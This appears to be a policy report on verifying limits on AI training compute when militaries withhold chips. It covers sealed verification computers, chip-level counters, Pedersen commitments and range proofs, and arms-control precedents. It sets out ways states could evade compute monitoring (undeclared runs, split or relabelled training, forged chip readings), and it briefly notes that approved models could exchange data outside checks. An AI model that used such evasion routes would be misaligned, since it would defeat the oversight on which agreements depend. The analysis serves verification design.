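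*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, proposes a way around this. The powerful chips would do the reruns, but nobody would have to trust them. Much simpler devices would compute the hashes, compare the results and control what leaves the room. Several processors from different supply chains would repeat the important steps, so that a rigged processor's results would differ from the others'. The design is promising in theory, but the draft explicitly invites readers to find mistakes in it.

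### Where the sealed computer would go

Harack and colleagues propose running the checks in a neutral, mutually verified data centre, probably in a country that is not closely aligned with either side. Both sides would inspect the building and its hardware during construction, monitor it afterwards and jointly control who and what enters or leaves. The other side's secret tests would be run there on the inspected state's encrypted records, and both sides would see the result. Each side might also keep the right to wipe or destroy the computers if it feared an attack.

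Construction could plausibly start immediately, but they acknowledge that securing such a building raises problems with no publicly known robust solution. They also suggest building several of them, so that no single host country could obstruct the agreement by closing one.

More basically, an intelligence agency would object to sending its intercepted messages abroad. Encryption protects them on the way, but the sealed computer must decrypt them to rerun the training. Under the working draft, confidential data never leaves the monitored facility, even encrypted, and the training is rerun in an isolated room there. A military is much more likely to accept this. The inspectors would then rely on a computer on their rival's territory, so they would need strong physical controls over the room and would need their own equipment inside it.

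When automated checks give an unclear answer, Harack and colleagues suggest sending in human assessors, who would examine the data the host allowed and report each judgement as a single bit, perhaps by raising a flag visible from far away. Because an assessor's memory can't be wiped like a computer's, the assessors might have to accept a ban on working for any government or major AI company for several years, or in the extreme case live in isolation, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most situations.

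They also describe a way to make the check much harder to ignore. The training cluster could lock each new model with two keys, one held by each side, and the inspectors would release theirs only after the model passed. A civilian company might tolerate the delay, but a military would have to ask a rival's permission to use its own model, possibly during a war.

A military might keep the location of its chips secret by putting them in a shipping container. Both sides would inspect the container at a shared facility, seal it and install sensors. The military could then take it anywhere as long as the sensors kept reporting. But a rival could set off electromagnetic pulses or small earthquakes and work out the container's position from when its sensors reacted. Harack and colleagues suggest countering this with shielding and less precise sensors, but call the idea highly speculative. They are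 also unsure whether states would ever accept a complete record of hashes for military hardware.

### Why a training run is harder to check than a warhead

Unlike a warhead's plutonium, which has the same properties whatever its owner calls it, a training run exists mainly as a record, most of which its owner writes.

The most obvious way to cheat is to leave a run undeclared. In the example, the agency's declared run takes three and a half days. If the same 1,000 H100s are available for the rest of a 30-day month, they could perform another 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the limit. The sealed computer would miss a secret run in that time even if it reran every declared interval perfectly, so it has to account for all the chips' time, including when they were supposedly idle.

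Devices on the network cables would detect some omissions, because a large run sends a lot of data between racks, but they would miss a run that stayed inside one rack. A rack of 72 H100-equivalents would need about 162 days to reach 10^24 FLOP and about 44 years to reach 10^26.

The owner could also split the training into several runs. Three runs of 4 × 10^23 FLOP would each pass, but if each later run started from the previous one's weights, the final model would have received 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The sealed computer can prevent this by adding up all the training in a model's lineage, which requires records of every earlier run, including any in civilian data centres. A model brought in without these records would have to fail or be treated as having already used the whole allowance.

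Relabelling is harder to deal with, because the answers from a permitted run of an approved model can be used to train another model elsewhere. An approved model with internet access could also exchange data with systems outside the check, which Harack and colleagues think may create problems that cannot be resolved. A classified cluster would probably have no internet connection, so such exchanges matter more for civilian data centres.

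Even honest records may not match exactly. Computers round off numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result, and the differences grow over a long run. The comparison therefore needs some tolerance, which gives a cheat some room, but too little tolerance will cause false alarms. According to the working draft, a full system would screen millions of pieces of work a day. With 5 million checks and an error rate of one in a million, the red light would come on about five times a day in an honest facility. The draft warns that an agreement would collapse if inspectors treated every error as cheating, but that a cheat could hide behind errors if they treated none as cheating.

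Yes-or-no answers can also leak secrets if inspectors get enough of them. An inspector who could choose the threshold might ask whether a run was below 5 × 10^23 FLOP, then below 2.5 × 10^23, and so on. Ten questions would narrow a total below 10^24 to within about 10^21. The treaty should therefore fix the question, the threshold and the dates in advance. Inspectors would still learn that the total was below the threshold, but this is fairly harmless. Warhead researchers accept a similar leak. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* describes a test in which inspectors could infer an upper limit on the object's mass, but the host could make that limit uselessly high by adding material to a filter in front of the detector.

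Some differences between warheads and training runs favour the inspectors. Marleau and colleagues doubt that inspectors could make many more than tens of measurements on each warhead, since each might take hours, but a sealed computer can repeat a calculation thousands of times. Both sides could also test the computer on unclassified training runs, including runs with deliberate violations, and invite outside experts to attack it, whereas nobody can hand out warheads for such tests.

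A cheating state also has to avoid detection every time. The working draft points out that a state hoping to stay in the agreement can't attack the system openly and try again if it fails. It would have to defeat the random sample, the network devices and any separate electricity measurement at the site in the same month, without leaving an unexplained gap in any of them. This is a good argument for using a barrier alongside other checks, but not for relying on the barrier alone, because a state with an undetectable way around it could use that method repeatedly.

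### Prototypes in 2026

Researchers are closer to answering the question about approved models than the one about total training. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed both at a workshop hosted by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, two AI safety organisations. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that proving which version of a model is running looks feasible with current methods. Companies also want this for their own reasons, such as detecting an employee who has tampered with a model. Anthropic has promised a prototype that would tie each output to a particular set of weights.

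Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that reruns a model's outputs and overcomes the problem of slight mismatches between results. This is the most useful result for a barrier based on sampling, but it covers running a model, not training one. The workshop's report lists evidence about training, including how much computation the training used, as a direction for future research.

Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted and proves what code is running, already exists on some AI chips. But it offers little protection against physical attacks, and a military has physical access to all its own chips, so inspectors could not rely on it alone. Current versions are also generally unsuitable for training or running the largest models. Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust a chip. They have historically taken many orders of magnitude more computation than the work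 they prove, although the gap has narrowed quickly over the past two years. According to the report, proofs fast enough to keep up with a leading model are increasingly plausible in the coming years.

Mauricio Baker of RAND outlined a way to check the idle chips. Inspectors would challenge a chip to show what is in its memory or prove that the memory has been erased. A chip whose memory is full of random numbers supplied by the inspectors has no room for a secret model. This could close the largest gap in sampled reruns if it worked across thousands of chips without interrupting the military's work too often.

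Waiting for a treaty before building any of this may be a mistake. Ten years passed between the American prototype at Los Alamos and the demonstration at Sarov, for a device that checked three things about plutonium. However, Luke considers general research into advanced information barriers a waste of resources, because designers can't tell what a barrier must hide until they know what it will measure and for whom. Britain and Norway likewise found that technical solutions depended heavily on the treaty they were meant to serve. For AI, engineers can usefully develop the parts that any agreement would need, such as network devices that compute hashes and training runs that can be repeated exactly. Only the military that owns the cluster can decide which questions it could safely answer, and it has little reason to work that out until someone proposes a specific one.

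## Chips that report only total use

A military that refuses to load its training records into a sealed computer might still let its chips report the total amount of computation they have done. Each accelerator would keep a running count and sign it, perhaps monthly, with a secret key installed at the factory. The site would then combine the signed counts and release only their sum. Inspectors would learn how much computation the excluded chips did in total, but not what it was for or which chips did it. An annual limit on FLOP would be very hard to check without something like this.

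### Hours, operations and energy

Nvidia's H100 already has counters for FLOP, instructions, memory accesses, network traffic and power, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). But engineers designed them to find faults, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that users can reset ordinary counters. A treaty would therefore need a secure meter that only counts upwards.

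Hours of use are the easiest to count, and cloud companies already bill by them, but they are a poor guide to training. Baker and colleagues note that a chip's utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task and the software. Inspectors can still use hours to set an upper limit on training by assuming that the chips trained efficiently the whole time. At the 50% utilisation that MIRI assumes, 10^24 FLOP takes about 281,000 chip-hours, or under four days on 3,200 H100s.

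A count of operations is closer to what a training threshold limits, but it tends to be too high because chips often repeat calculations during training to avoid storing the results. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a declared run of 10^25 FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. Inspectors could subtract an allowance for repeated work, but a cheat would claim the same allowance and use it for more training. It would be safer to count every operation and set the limit high enough to allow for repetition.

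Energy is the hardest reading to fake, because a separate electricity meter can check it. But tests by Kimpson and colleagues on A100 chips showed that it is a poor guide to FLOP. When a chip runs at a higher clock speed, for example, its power use rises faster than its output.

Energy is more useful for checking the other two readings. Suppose 3,200 H100s report 1 million chip-hours in a month. At 1.4 kW per chip, plus 20% for cooling and losses, those hours should have used about 1,700 MWh. If the site's meter shows 3,400 MWh, idle chips might explain some of the difference and hidden chips the rest.

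None of these readings shows whether the chips were training a model or running one. If 3,200 H100s work all year, they perform about 10^26 FLOP, whether they are training one huge model or answering analysts' questions. A total below the training threshold would prove that nobody at the site completed a forbidden run that year. If the threshold were MIRI's 10^24 FLOP, staying below it would again limit the site to about 32 chips working all year.

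The working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that totals are also too coarse for an agreement that restricts which models a state may run or what it may use them for, and so calls for evidence about each piece of work. This is a fair criticism of totals as the only check on an agreement, but a military would find the alternative much more intrusive.

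### A separate total for each model

A more informative version would count the operations used to produce each model. It would rely on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, a design that the British research agency ARIA commissioned researchers to explore. A flexHEG adds a small "guarantee processor" that monitors the accelerator's work, inside an enclosure that resists tampering or shows evidence of it.

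*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a system in which each accelerator's guarantee processor would attach a receipt to every result sent to another accelerator, recording the operations behind that result. Adding up the receipts, back to the random numbers that training started from, would give the total number of operations used to produce the finished model. A state could then run its approved models all year without using up its training allowance.

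Adding up operations across chips can count the same work twice. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give an example in which one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which performs another 1,000 and sends it back. If each receipt contained only a single total, the first chip would add its own 2,000 to the 3,000 on the receipt and get 5,000. To prevent this, each receipt lists each contributing chip's operations separately, and the receiver keeps the highest figure it has seen for each chip. For a million chips, the list would take up only about 30 megabytes.

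A cheat could also stop a run just below the limit, take the partly trained model out and bring it back in as fresh data. Petrie and Aarne suggest holding unexplained data outside for a few months before the chips may use it. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP and a three-month delay, they estimate that reaching 10^27 FLOP would take at least 30 months.

Tracking each model this way requires much more than a counter, however. The guarantee processor has to monitor everything that enters and leaves the accelerator, and Ansari notes that nobody has published how much this would slow the accelerator down.

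### Adding up readings without showing them

The site's owner can see its chips' readings, but it is hard to convince inspectors that the sum is right without showing them the individual readings.

Suppose a chip's reading is x. The chip picks a secret random number r and publishes

C = g^x h^r

Here g and h are public numbers, and the chip keeps only the remainder after dividing the result by a large public prime. Cryptographers call C a Pedersen commitment. Outsiders can't work out x from C, and the site can't later substitute a different value for x.

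Multiplying the commitments adds up the readings inside them:

C₁ × C₂ × C₃ = g^(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) h^(r₁ + r₂ + r₃)

A small example uses the prime 23, with g = 2 and h = 3. Three chips have worked for 3,000, 1,000 and 4,000 hours, and the ceiling is 10,000.

| Chip | Reading x (thousands of hours) | Random number r | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 18 |
| C | 4 | 9 | 12 |
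| Total | 8 | 17 | 2 |

Inspectors see only the three commitments, 13, 18 and 12. They multiply these to get 2,808, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 23. The site then announces that the readings add up to 8 and the random numbers to 17. Inspectors calculate 2^8 × 3^17, find that it also leaves a remainder of 2, and accept 8 as the total.

Inspectors learn nothing about chip A's reading from its commitment of 13, because every possible reading could have produced it. A reading of 0 gives 13 if the random number is 5, a reading of 1 gives 13 if it is 9, and a reading of 10 gives 13 if it is 1. To work out the reading, inspectors would need chip A's random number, which they see only as part of the sum.

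A military that doesn't want to reveal even the total can use a range proof. The ceiling is public, so inspectors can calculate g^10 / C from the combined commitment C. This gives them a commitment to the gap between the ceiling and the total (2 in the example). To prove that the gap isn't negative, the site writes it in binary, publishes a commitment to each digit, and gives a zero-knowledge proof that every digit is 0 or 1 and that the digits make up the gap. In this kind of arithmetic, a negative gap would appear as an enormous number and need far more digits than the rules allow. The inspectors learn only that the total is at most 10,000 hours.

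Each chip should also attach a range proof to its commitment. Otherwise a rigged chip could commit to a negative reading and cancel out another chip's reading in the total.

The example is too small to be secure. With a prime of 23, anyone can work out that 3 equals 2^8, and a site that knew this could claim any total it liked for its commitments. Real systems use primes hundreds of digits long, which put the equivalent calculation out of reach of ordinary computers but not of a large quantum computer. A state with such a computer still couldn't uncover old readings, but it could then falsify its own totals. Petrie and Aarne recommend signatures that would survive quantum computers, and an agreement meant to last for decades would need commitments that did too.

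A state with five excluded sites could multiply their commitments together in the same way and prove that the national total was below the ceiling, without revealing how it had divided the work among them.

### The warhead escrow

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) describes the nearest precedent in arms control, an escrow designed with North Korea in mind. The United States wanted a complete declaration of the country's nuclear sites at the start of talks, but North Korea had reason to fear that the declaration would become a list of targets if the talks failed. Under the escrow, North Korea would commit to the whole declaration at once but reveal it one site at a time.

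Philippe and colleagues lay a grid of 151,200 points, about a mile apart, over a map of North Korea. Every point gets a commitment, although they expect only 100 to 200 to contain a site. They hash the commitments in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and so on for 18 rounds until one short hash is left. North Korean diplomats could bring that hash to the negotiations on a piece of paper.

North Korea would reveal a site by disclosing that site's entry and the 18 hashes that link it to the final hash. If anyone had changed the entry since the start of the talks, the final hash would not match. If the United States suspected a site, it could supply the coordinates, and North Korea would have to show whether it had declared anything there. An undeclared site would lead to a special inspection, which would give North Korea a reason to declare everything from the beginning.

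An earlier paper, *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017), deals more directly with limits on totals. It starts from the problem of confirming an upper limit on a state's warheads when the state is reluctant to declare them.

Perry and Zhukov (2025) extend the idea to individual warheads in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*. Each warhead has a chain of commitments covering its whole life, and each new entry comes with a zero-knowledge proof that the treaty allowed the change. Their system combines an American hash standard with a Russian one, so it remains secure as long as either standard does. The team they worked with showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

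The proofs in this system are reliable only if the two governments' warhead databases are accurate. Perry and Zhukov expect them to be, because a government that kept false records could lose track of its own weapons. Losing track of a few hundred chips would be much less dangerous for a military, so the chip scheme has each chip sign its own reading.

An escrow would still help with excluded chips. On the day an agreement started, a military could hand over one hash covering the location and serial number of every chip it was withholding. It could later reveal a site's entry after closing the site, or a single rack's entry during a visit. If a rival found a secret cluster, the military could not add it to the original declaration without detection. But a rival could find every site by asking about each point on the map, so the agreement would have to limit how many questions it could ask.

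### Getting the total out of a closed site

A classified computer hall would probably have an air gap, meaning no network connection to the outside. Staff could still report the total fairly easily, because the total and its range proof take up only a few kilobytes. They could print these as a few square barcodes and carry them to the gate.

The separate commitments from 3,200 chips would take up a few megabytes and could leave the site on a disc. The military would have reason to worry about this, because commitments look like random numbers and a rigged chip could hide stolen data in them. It would be safer for inspectors to check the commitments on a computer at the site and leave with only the result. Baker and colleagues suggest something similar for sensor readings, following the IAEA's practice of reading equipment logs at the facility while the owner supervises.

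Inspectors also need to supply a fresh number for each report, or the site could reuse a report from a month of low use. Staff could type the number in by hand, but the military might fear that it was a hidden command. The military could therefore mix the inspectors' number with a random number of its own, so that the inspectors couldn't choose what the chips received.

The more often a site publishes totals, the more they reveal. An annual total shows only roughly how much computing the military does, but daily totals would expose the tempo of its operations, just as live power readings would.

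Range proofs would hide most of this. Each day, the chips could make a cryptographic commitment to that day's total. At the end of the month, the site could prove that every total was below a daily limit without revealing the totals themselves. As with delayed power readings, the proof would come too late to stop a run that took less than a month. A site that asked for permission to exceed its limit would also reveal that something unusual was happening.

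If a state published a national total and later gave separate totals for all its sites but one, anyone, including inspectors, could work out the remaining site's total by subtraction. The treaty should therefore fix in advance which chips the state adds together.

### Why each side would distrust the other's chips

The mathematics guarantees that the site has added the readings correctly, but not that the readings are true. If a military extracted a chip's signing key, it could sign false readings on an ordinary laptop.

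Manufacturers try to protect these keys. Nvidia, for example, fuses the H100's keys into the chip during manufacture. But the record of such protections is mixed at best, according to Baker and colleagues. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high official certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's features for confidential computing and for protecting the keys at the base of a chip's security. Some products, including the iPhone, have improved, but hardware security academics told Baker and colleagues that chip companies rarely invite leading research labs to attack their products.

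The military's physical access to its own chips makes the problem worse, as it does for confidential computing. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, pointed out that companies don't usually design commercial versions of these features to withstand such an attacker. *AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that signed reports from inside an adversary's data centre probably won't be enough on their own against a state.

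A counter doesn't need perfect protection. Petrie and Aarne argue that for checking past work, it is enough if tampering with many devices would leave evidence, because the device doesn't have to stop anyone from doing anything. An enclosure that disables the chip when opened is harder to build. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, only four products held the top US government rating for that kind of protection, and none was an AI accelerator.

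Someone still has to examine the enclosures for evidence of tampering, or the owner could open them without being caught. Inspectors who can't enter the hall could choose serial numbers at random and have the military bring those accelerators to a room at the gate.

The chips' country of origin also matters. If a Chinese military site used American accelerators, its commanders would worry that the chips contained a backdoor, a hidden way for outsiders to get information out or take control. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States to prove where its chips are with its Fleet Intelligence software, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. Nvidia will also send people to check in person (Udinmwen 2026, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*). These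 rules are meant to stop smuggling and don't apply to armies, but they show that an American company can make foreign customers report on their hardware.

Remote shutdown would worry the Chinese military even more. Some proposals would give each chip a licence that a regulator must renew. In one version, a chip with an expired licence would run at 1% of its normal performance. Ansari thinks the main objection is political, since many states would refuse to give anyone that much leverage over them. A military would be especially reluctant because a rival could withhold the licence at the start of a war.

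If the site used Chinese accelerators instead, the military would have less to worry about, but American inspectors could not be sure the reported total was accurate. The designer might have built the counter to record only half the work, or kept copies of the signing keys. Inspectors could run a task of known size and check the reading against it, though a chip might be able to detect the test. Taking apart a random sample of chips would be harder than taking apart warhead detectors, because a modern chip can have up to 100 layers and its designer would have to reveal trade secrets.

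The United States would have the same problem in reverse. Its armed forces are unlikely to buy Chinese accelerators, but China would have no reason to trust the counters in American ones. If the two governments agreed on a common meter, the Pentagon's classified computers would have to contain a device that China had helped design.

A small, separate meter would be easier for both sides to accept than a counter inside a proprietary accelerator. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the meter's design and, as in the sealed computer, having three processors from different manufacturers check each other, with any two of the three able to decide the result. Any change to the software could require approval from several governments. For a military exclusion, the most valuable reassurance would be a meter that cannot slow or stop the accelerator. Reporting totals doesn't require that ability, so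 negotiators should leave it out.

### Progress since 2024

In January 2024, CNAS estimated that it would take two to five years to develop ideal on-chip mechanisms that could withstand a state cheating in secret. Less secure versions might take only months. According to Ansari, the same study also estimated that the new chips would take about four years to become widespread enough.

Almost three years later, the early end of the range has passed without a treaty-grade counter. In April 2026 Ansari still rated on-chip metering as needing research and development, the second-lowest of four levels of readiness, and compared three ways to build it:

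| Design | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Use the counters already on the chip | Cheapest and quickest | Weakest against a determined cheat |
| Put one guarantee processor in a protected enclosure | Easier to protect physically | One successful attack defeats it |
| Spread thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip | No single point of failure | Every block is physically exposed |

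Ansari suggests using existing counters for domestic rules, where operators mostly cooperate, and guarantee processors for international ones. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, likewise think flexHEGs would have their most distinctive advantages in agreements between states.

FlexHEGs have gone from an idea to early prototypes, one of which relies on detailed power measurements. Funding is modest. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research in 2024, with another $2–10 million expected for hardware mechanisms generally in 2025.

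The commentary *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* suggests taking about a year off the CNAS estimate for ideal solutions. It cites work on flexHEGs and anti-tampering companies such as Tamper Sec and Earendil, but notes that there is little public information about how secure their products are.

Manufacturers could build guarantee processors into new accelerators, but Petrie and Aarne expect the new chips to take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones at the frontier of AI after a manufacturer begins serious work. Retrofitting would be faster. Engineers could plug a guarantee processor into a spare slot in the server, or replace the network card, which already handles data travelling between servers. Amazon already fits its own network cards to some Nvidia systems. But a retrofitted device is easier to disconnect from the accelerator, so it needs a stronger enclosure.

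Fitting new meters to every accelerator in the world would take years, but an excluded site might have only 3,200. A state could reasonably agree that any chip it withholds from inspection must have an approved meter, and keep older chips in inspected data centres. As a rough guide, Petrie and Aarne consider an extra cost of 1–2% tolerable in ordinary circumstances and 5% tolerable if regulations demand it. For 3,200 H100s, 5% would be about $5 million.

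The cryptography is more developed than the hardware, since commitments and range proofs are established techniques. Naci Cankaya, who wrote the working draft on low-trust verification, has since called its latest version outdated because it underestimated how soon more general zero-knowledge proofs would be practical.

### Chips that don't report

Suppose the site in the three-chip example leaves out chip C. The product of the two remaining commitments is a valid commitment to a total of 4,000 hours, and the range proof still works, so no one can tell from the mathematics that a chip is missing.

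Inspectors can prevent this for chips they know about by keeping a register of serial numbers and demanding a signed commitment for each chip. A chip that is broken or switched off can't sign anything, so the agreement needs a rule for chips that don't report. As in the inventory, the safest rule is to count such a chip as working the whole time until the military hands it over for checking. If 100 of the 3,200 chips failed to report for a 30-day month, inspectors would add 72,000 chip-hours to the total.

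The register covers only the chips listed on it. A state could publish accurate totals from one data hall while training a forbidden model in another, so inspectors would still need other ways to find undeclared clusters.

Chips that could not run without permission would partly solve this, because a hidden cluster would be useless to its owner. But they would bring back the remote shutdown that militaries fear most, and existing accelerators would still work without permission. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion.

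## How far states have let exclusions be narrowed

Every way of bounding excluded compute requires a military to reveal something, and a government that dislikes the terms can refuse to sign. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) uses a formal model of the transparency-security tradeoff to explain when governments refuse.

### When no level of monitoring works

In the model, one state might secretly build up its arms, and its rival must decide whether to trust it. In each period, the first state chooses whether to admit monitors and whether to attempt a secret buildup, which costs something and may fail. If the rival detects an attempt, the deal collapses and the two return to conflict, which can mean a war or an arms race.

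In simplified notation, a deal deters secret cheating if

δ[p + d(1 − p)]S ≥ δp(W − V) − k

Here p is the chance that an attempt succeeds in one period, and d is the chance that monitors detect an attempt that has not yet succeeded. W is the cheater's position after success, V is its position after punishment, and k is the cost of trying. S is what the two states together save by avoiding conflict, so it is also the most the rival can offer as a reward for compliance. The discount factor δ is slightly below 1 because the consequences come a period later.

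Better monitoring raises d, so there is a minimum level that makes cheating unattractive. But monitoring also teaches the rival things that would help it in a conflict. The deal holds only if

1 + δR − k + δ[pW + (1 − p)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

R is what the rival would get by starting a conflict using everything its inspectors had learned. The right-hand side is the total benefit the two states have to share. If the two states' best alternatives to the deal add up to more than that, no division of the benefits will keep both in it. Monitoring therefore also has a maximum level, and if the minimum is above the maximum, no deal is possible.

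Suppose, using invented numbers, that peace is worth 100 to the two states together, and that conflict would leave the inspected state with 30 and its rival with 50. Successful cheating would raise the inspected state's payoff from conflict to 80, each attempt to cheat would reduce its payoff by 1, and δ is 0.99.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds in one period | Lowest chance of detection that deters it | Most that inspections can safely add to the rival's 50 |
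|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 16 |
| 30% | 57% | 6 |

The middle column leaves out any effect of inspections on the conflict itself. Faster cheating makes agreement harder. The rival needs much more monitoring, and the inspected state can tolerate much less because it has more to gain by expelling the inspectors and arming openly.

A good argument for a ceiling on excluded compute is that a smaller exclusion lengthens breakout time, so a state is less likely to succeed before others notice. Other states could then accept less intrusive checks on the chips that remain.

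How much monitoring an agreement needs also depends on its purpose. Coe and Vaynman point out that holding a technically skilled state to 100 nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than holding it to zero, because a few secret weapons would change the balance less. The same reasoning helps explain why *Plan A* tolerates far more hidden compute than the MIRI draft.

Coe and Vaynman's model is discouraging for military compute, because inspections are riskier when a state keeps other secrets in the same place, and they single out weapons factories and military bases. They use this to explain the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which provided for extensive monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. In effect, Iran got a military exclusion with no upper limit. Coe and Vaynman defend the deal, arguing that Iran might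 have found full transparency too dangerous and that partial transparency can be enough.

States have also resisted disclosures far more limited than access to a base. In the early 1930s, the British Admiralty opposed inspections because some of its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. The First Lord worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard", which would have shown France that Britain's promise to defend it was worth little. A military with fewer accelerators than its allies think it has would have the same reason to hide even the total number.

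The tradeoff between secrecy and inspection can change. In talks on intermediate-range missiles from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors could have studied American stealth technology and radar. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States proposed intrusive inspections at only one production site and a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals opposed inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence. Both governments now thought they could accept the inspections, although the missiles were as secret as before.

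### Technology that everyone uses

Later research in political science identifies two properties that make the tradeoff worse for some technologies than for others. One is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. The other is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, because an inspector who examines something common also learns about many other things.

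Nuclear technology is hard to classify as military or civilian, but it has few uses, so an inspector at an enrichment plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. This has allowed states to accept intrusive inspections. Warships have many roles, but they look different from cargo ships, so the naval powers of the 1920s could monitor limits on them through ordinary intelligence work.

The worst case is a technology that is both hard to classify and widely used. Of the 24 military technologies in the research, five had both properties for at least part of their history: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology and space systems. States reached an arms control agreement on only one of them, biotechnology, while it had both properties. That agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no formal verification system.

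The United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed to limit anti-satellite weapons in three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989. The Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems because it could wreck satellites as well as repair them. The United States insisted that the shuttle was civilian but could not find a way to prove it. Inspections might have settled the matter, but American officials thought they would expose too much about the satellites their armed forces relied on.

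The research predicts that AI will have the same two properties, and that limits on military AI will fail for the same reasons. It suggests that states regulate how armed forces use AI, because other states can observe some of the effects. This would be little help for an agreement about training, since other states might not observe any effects until the forbidden model was already in use.

The prediction may be too pessimistic for compute, for two reasons. First, the research covers weapons and their delivery vehicles but deliberately leaves out components such as microprocessors, so it offers no direct evidence about agreements to count chips. Second, if an agreement limits all large training runs, inspectors don't have to decide whether a run is military. An exclusion for military compute raises that question again, but under a ceiling, the number of withheld chips matters more than what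 the state calls them.

### Four disputes over what to withhold

In four cases since the 1990s, governments have bargained over what inspectors could not see. The United States was the reluctant party in three of them and a leading negotiator in the fourth.

| Case | What the state withheld | What it conceded | Who joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Any site where the president thinks an inspection may threaten national security | Declarations, routine inspections and destruction of its chemical weapons | The United States and 192 others |
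| Protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, 2001 | Everything the protocol would have opened | Nothing new | Nobody, because the talks collapsed |
| US Additional Protocol with the IAEA, in force since 2009 | Activities of direct national security significance, and related places and information | Wider declarations and access at civilian nuclear sites | The United States, alongside more than 100 states with protocols of their own |
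| India's separation plan, 2006 | Eight of 22 power reactors, its fast breeder reactors and its weapons sites | Permanent inspection of the other 14 | India gained nuclear trade but stayed outside the NPT |

The Chemical Weapons Convention does not allow reservations to its articles, so Congress put the president's power to refuse inspections into the 1998 domestic law that implements it. The Senate had also insisted that no samples collected in the United States leave the country for analysis. A refusal would probably break the treaty, but no president has had to decide whether to refuse, because no state has ever requested a challenge inspection. Russia and Iran both ratified the Convention in November 1997, after the Senate had attached its conditions, so they evidently did not regard those conditions as a reason to stay out.

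The biological weapons talks had the opposite outcome. After more than six years of negotiation, states had a draft protocol that would have required them to declare certain laboratories, including some that worked on defences against biological weapons. It also provided for random visits and for investigations of suspected violations, during which hosts could have used managed access. In July 2001 the United States rejected the whole approach, arguing that the protocol would not do enough to catch cheats and would put national security and business secrets at risk. These objections closely match Coe and Vaynman's hardest case, in which monitoring reveals too little to detect cheating but too much to keep the host secure.

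With the IAEA, the United States negotiated from a stronger position. The NPT does not oblige states with nuclear weapons to accept inspections, and the United States volunteered for them partly to persuade other countries to accept them too. The US Additional Protocol, an agreement that widens the IAEA's access, follows the standard text but adds a national security exclusion. It also lets the United States use managed access near sensitive activities. States without nuclear weapons accepted this arrangement even though they have no equivalent exclusion, but they had already accepted a more basic inequality when they joined the NPT.

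India's plan is the closest analogue to a military exclusion for compute. India divided one industry into a civilian part that inspectors could visit and a part they could not, and it kept the right to decide whether each future reactor would be civilian. The plan did not limit how much plutonium the eight withheld reactors could make. Critics objected that imported fuel for the civilian reactors would free India's own scarce uranium for weapons. Similarly, a state that could import accelerators for its inspected data centres could send more of its domestically produced chips to the military, so a ceiling has to count domestic chips too.

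The four arrangements excluded named facilities or a type of activity, usually let the government decide what qualified, and did not cap the quantity withheld. A bounded exclusion for compute would therefore require governments to concede more than any of these did, although the Chemical Weapons Convention's one-tonne allowance shows that states will accept a numerical limit in some circumstances.

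Four cases cannot show how likely a state is to accept a given rule. They are also a biased selection, because governments that never reached negotiations left no dispute to study. Secrecy was only one influence on each outcome. Congress had ordered the destruction of most American chemical weapons in 1985, so the United States gave up little by joining the Convention, and India wanted reactor fuel. Domestic politics can matter as much as the terms. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty caused by leadership changes or social unrest can make agreements between adversaries possible.

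The cases show that a national security exclusion need not stop other states from joining an agreement, and that the promise of managed access does not always satisfy a military power. They don't show whether an exclusion would survive a serious accusation, because nobody has tested one that way.

### Military exemptions in AI law

Lawmakers who have written rules for AI have mostly left armed forces out. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a ministry or a private contractor. The Act does apply if such a system is later used for policing or a civilian purpose, and it covers products sold for both military and civilian use.

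The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and it places extra duties on the company that sells such a model. A defence ministry that trained an equally large model purely for its own use would have none of these duties and would not have to report how much compute it had used.

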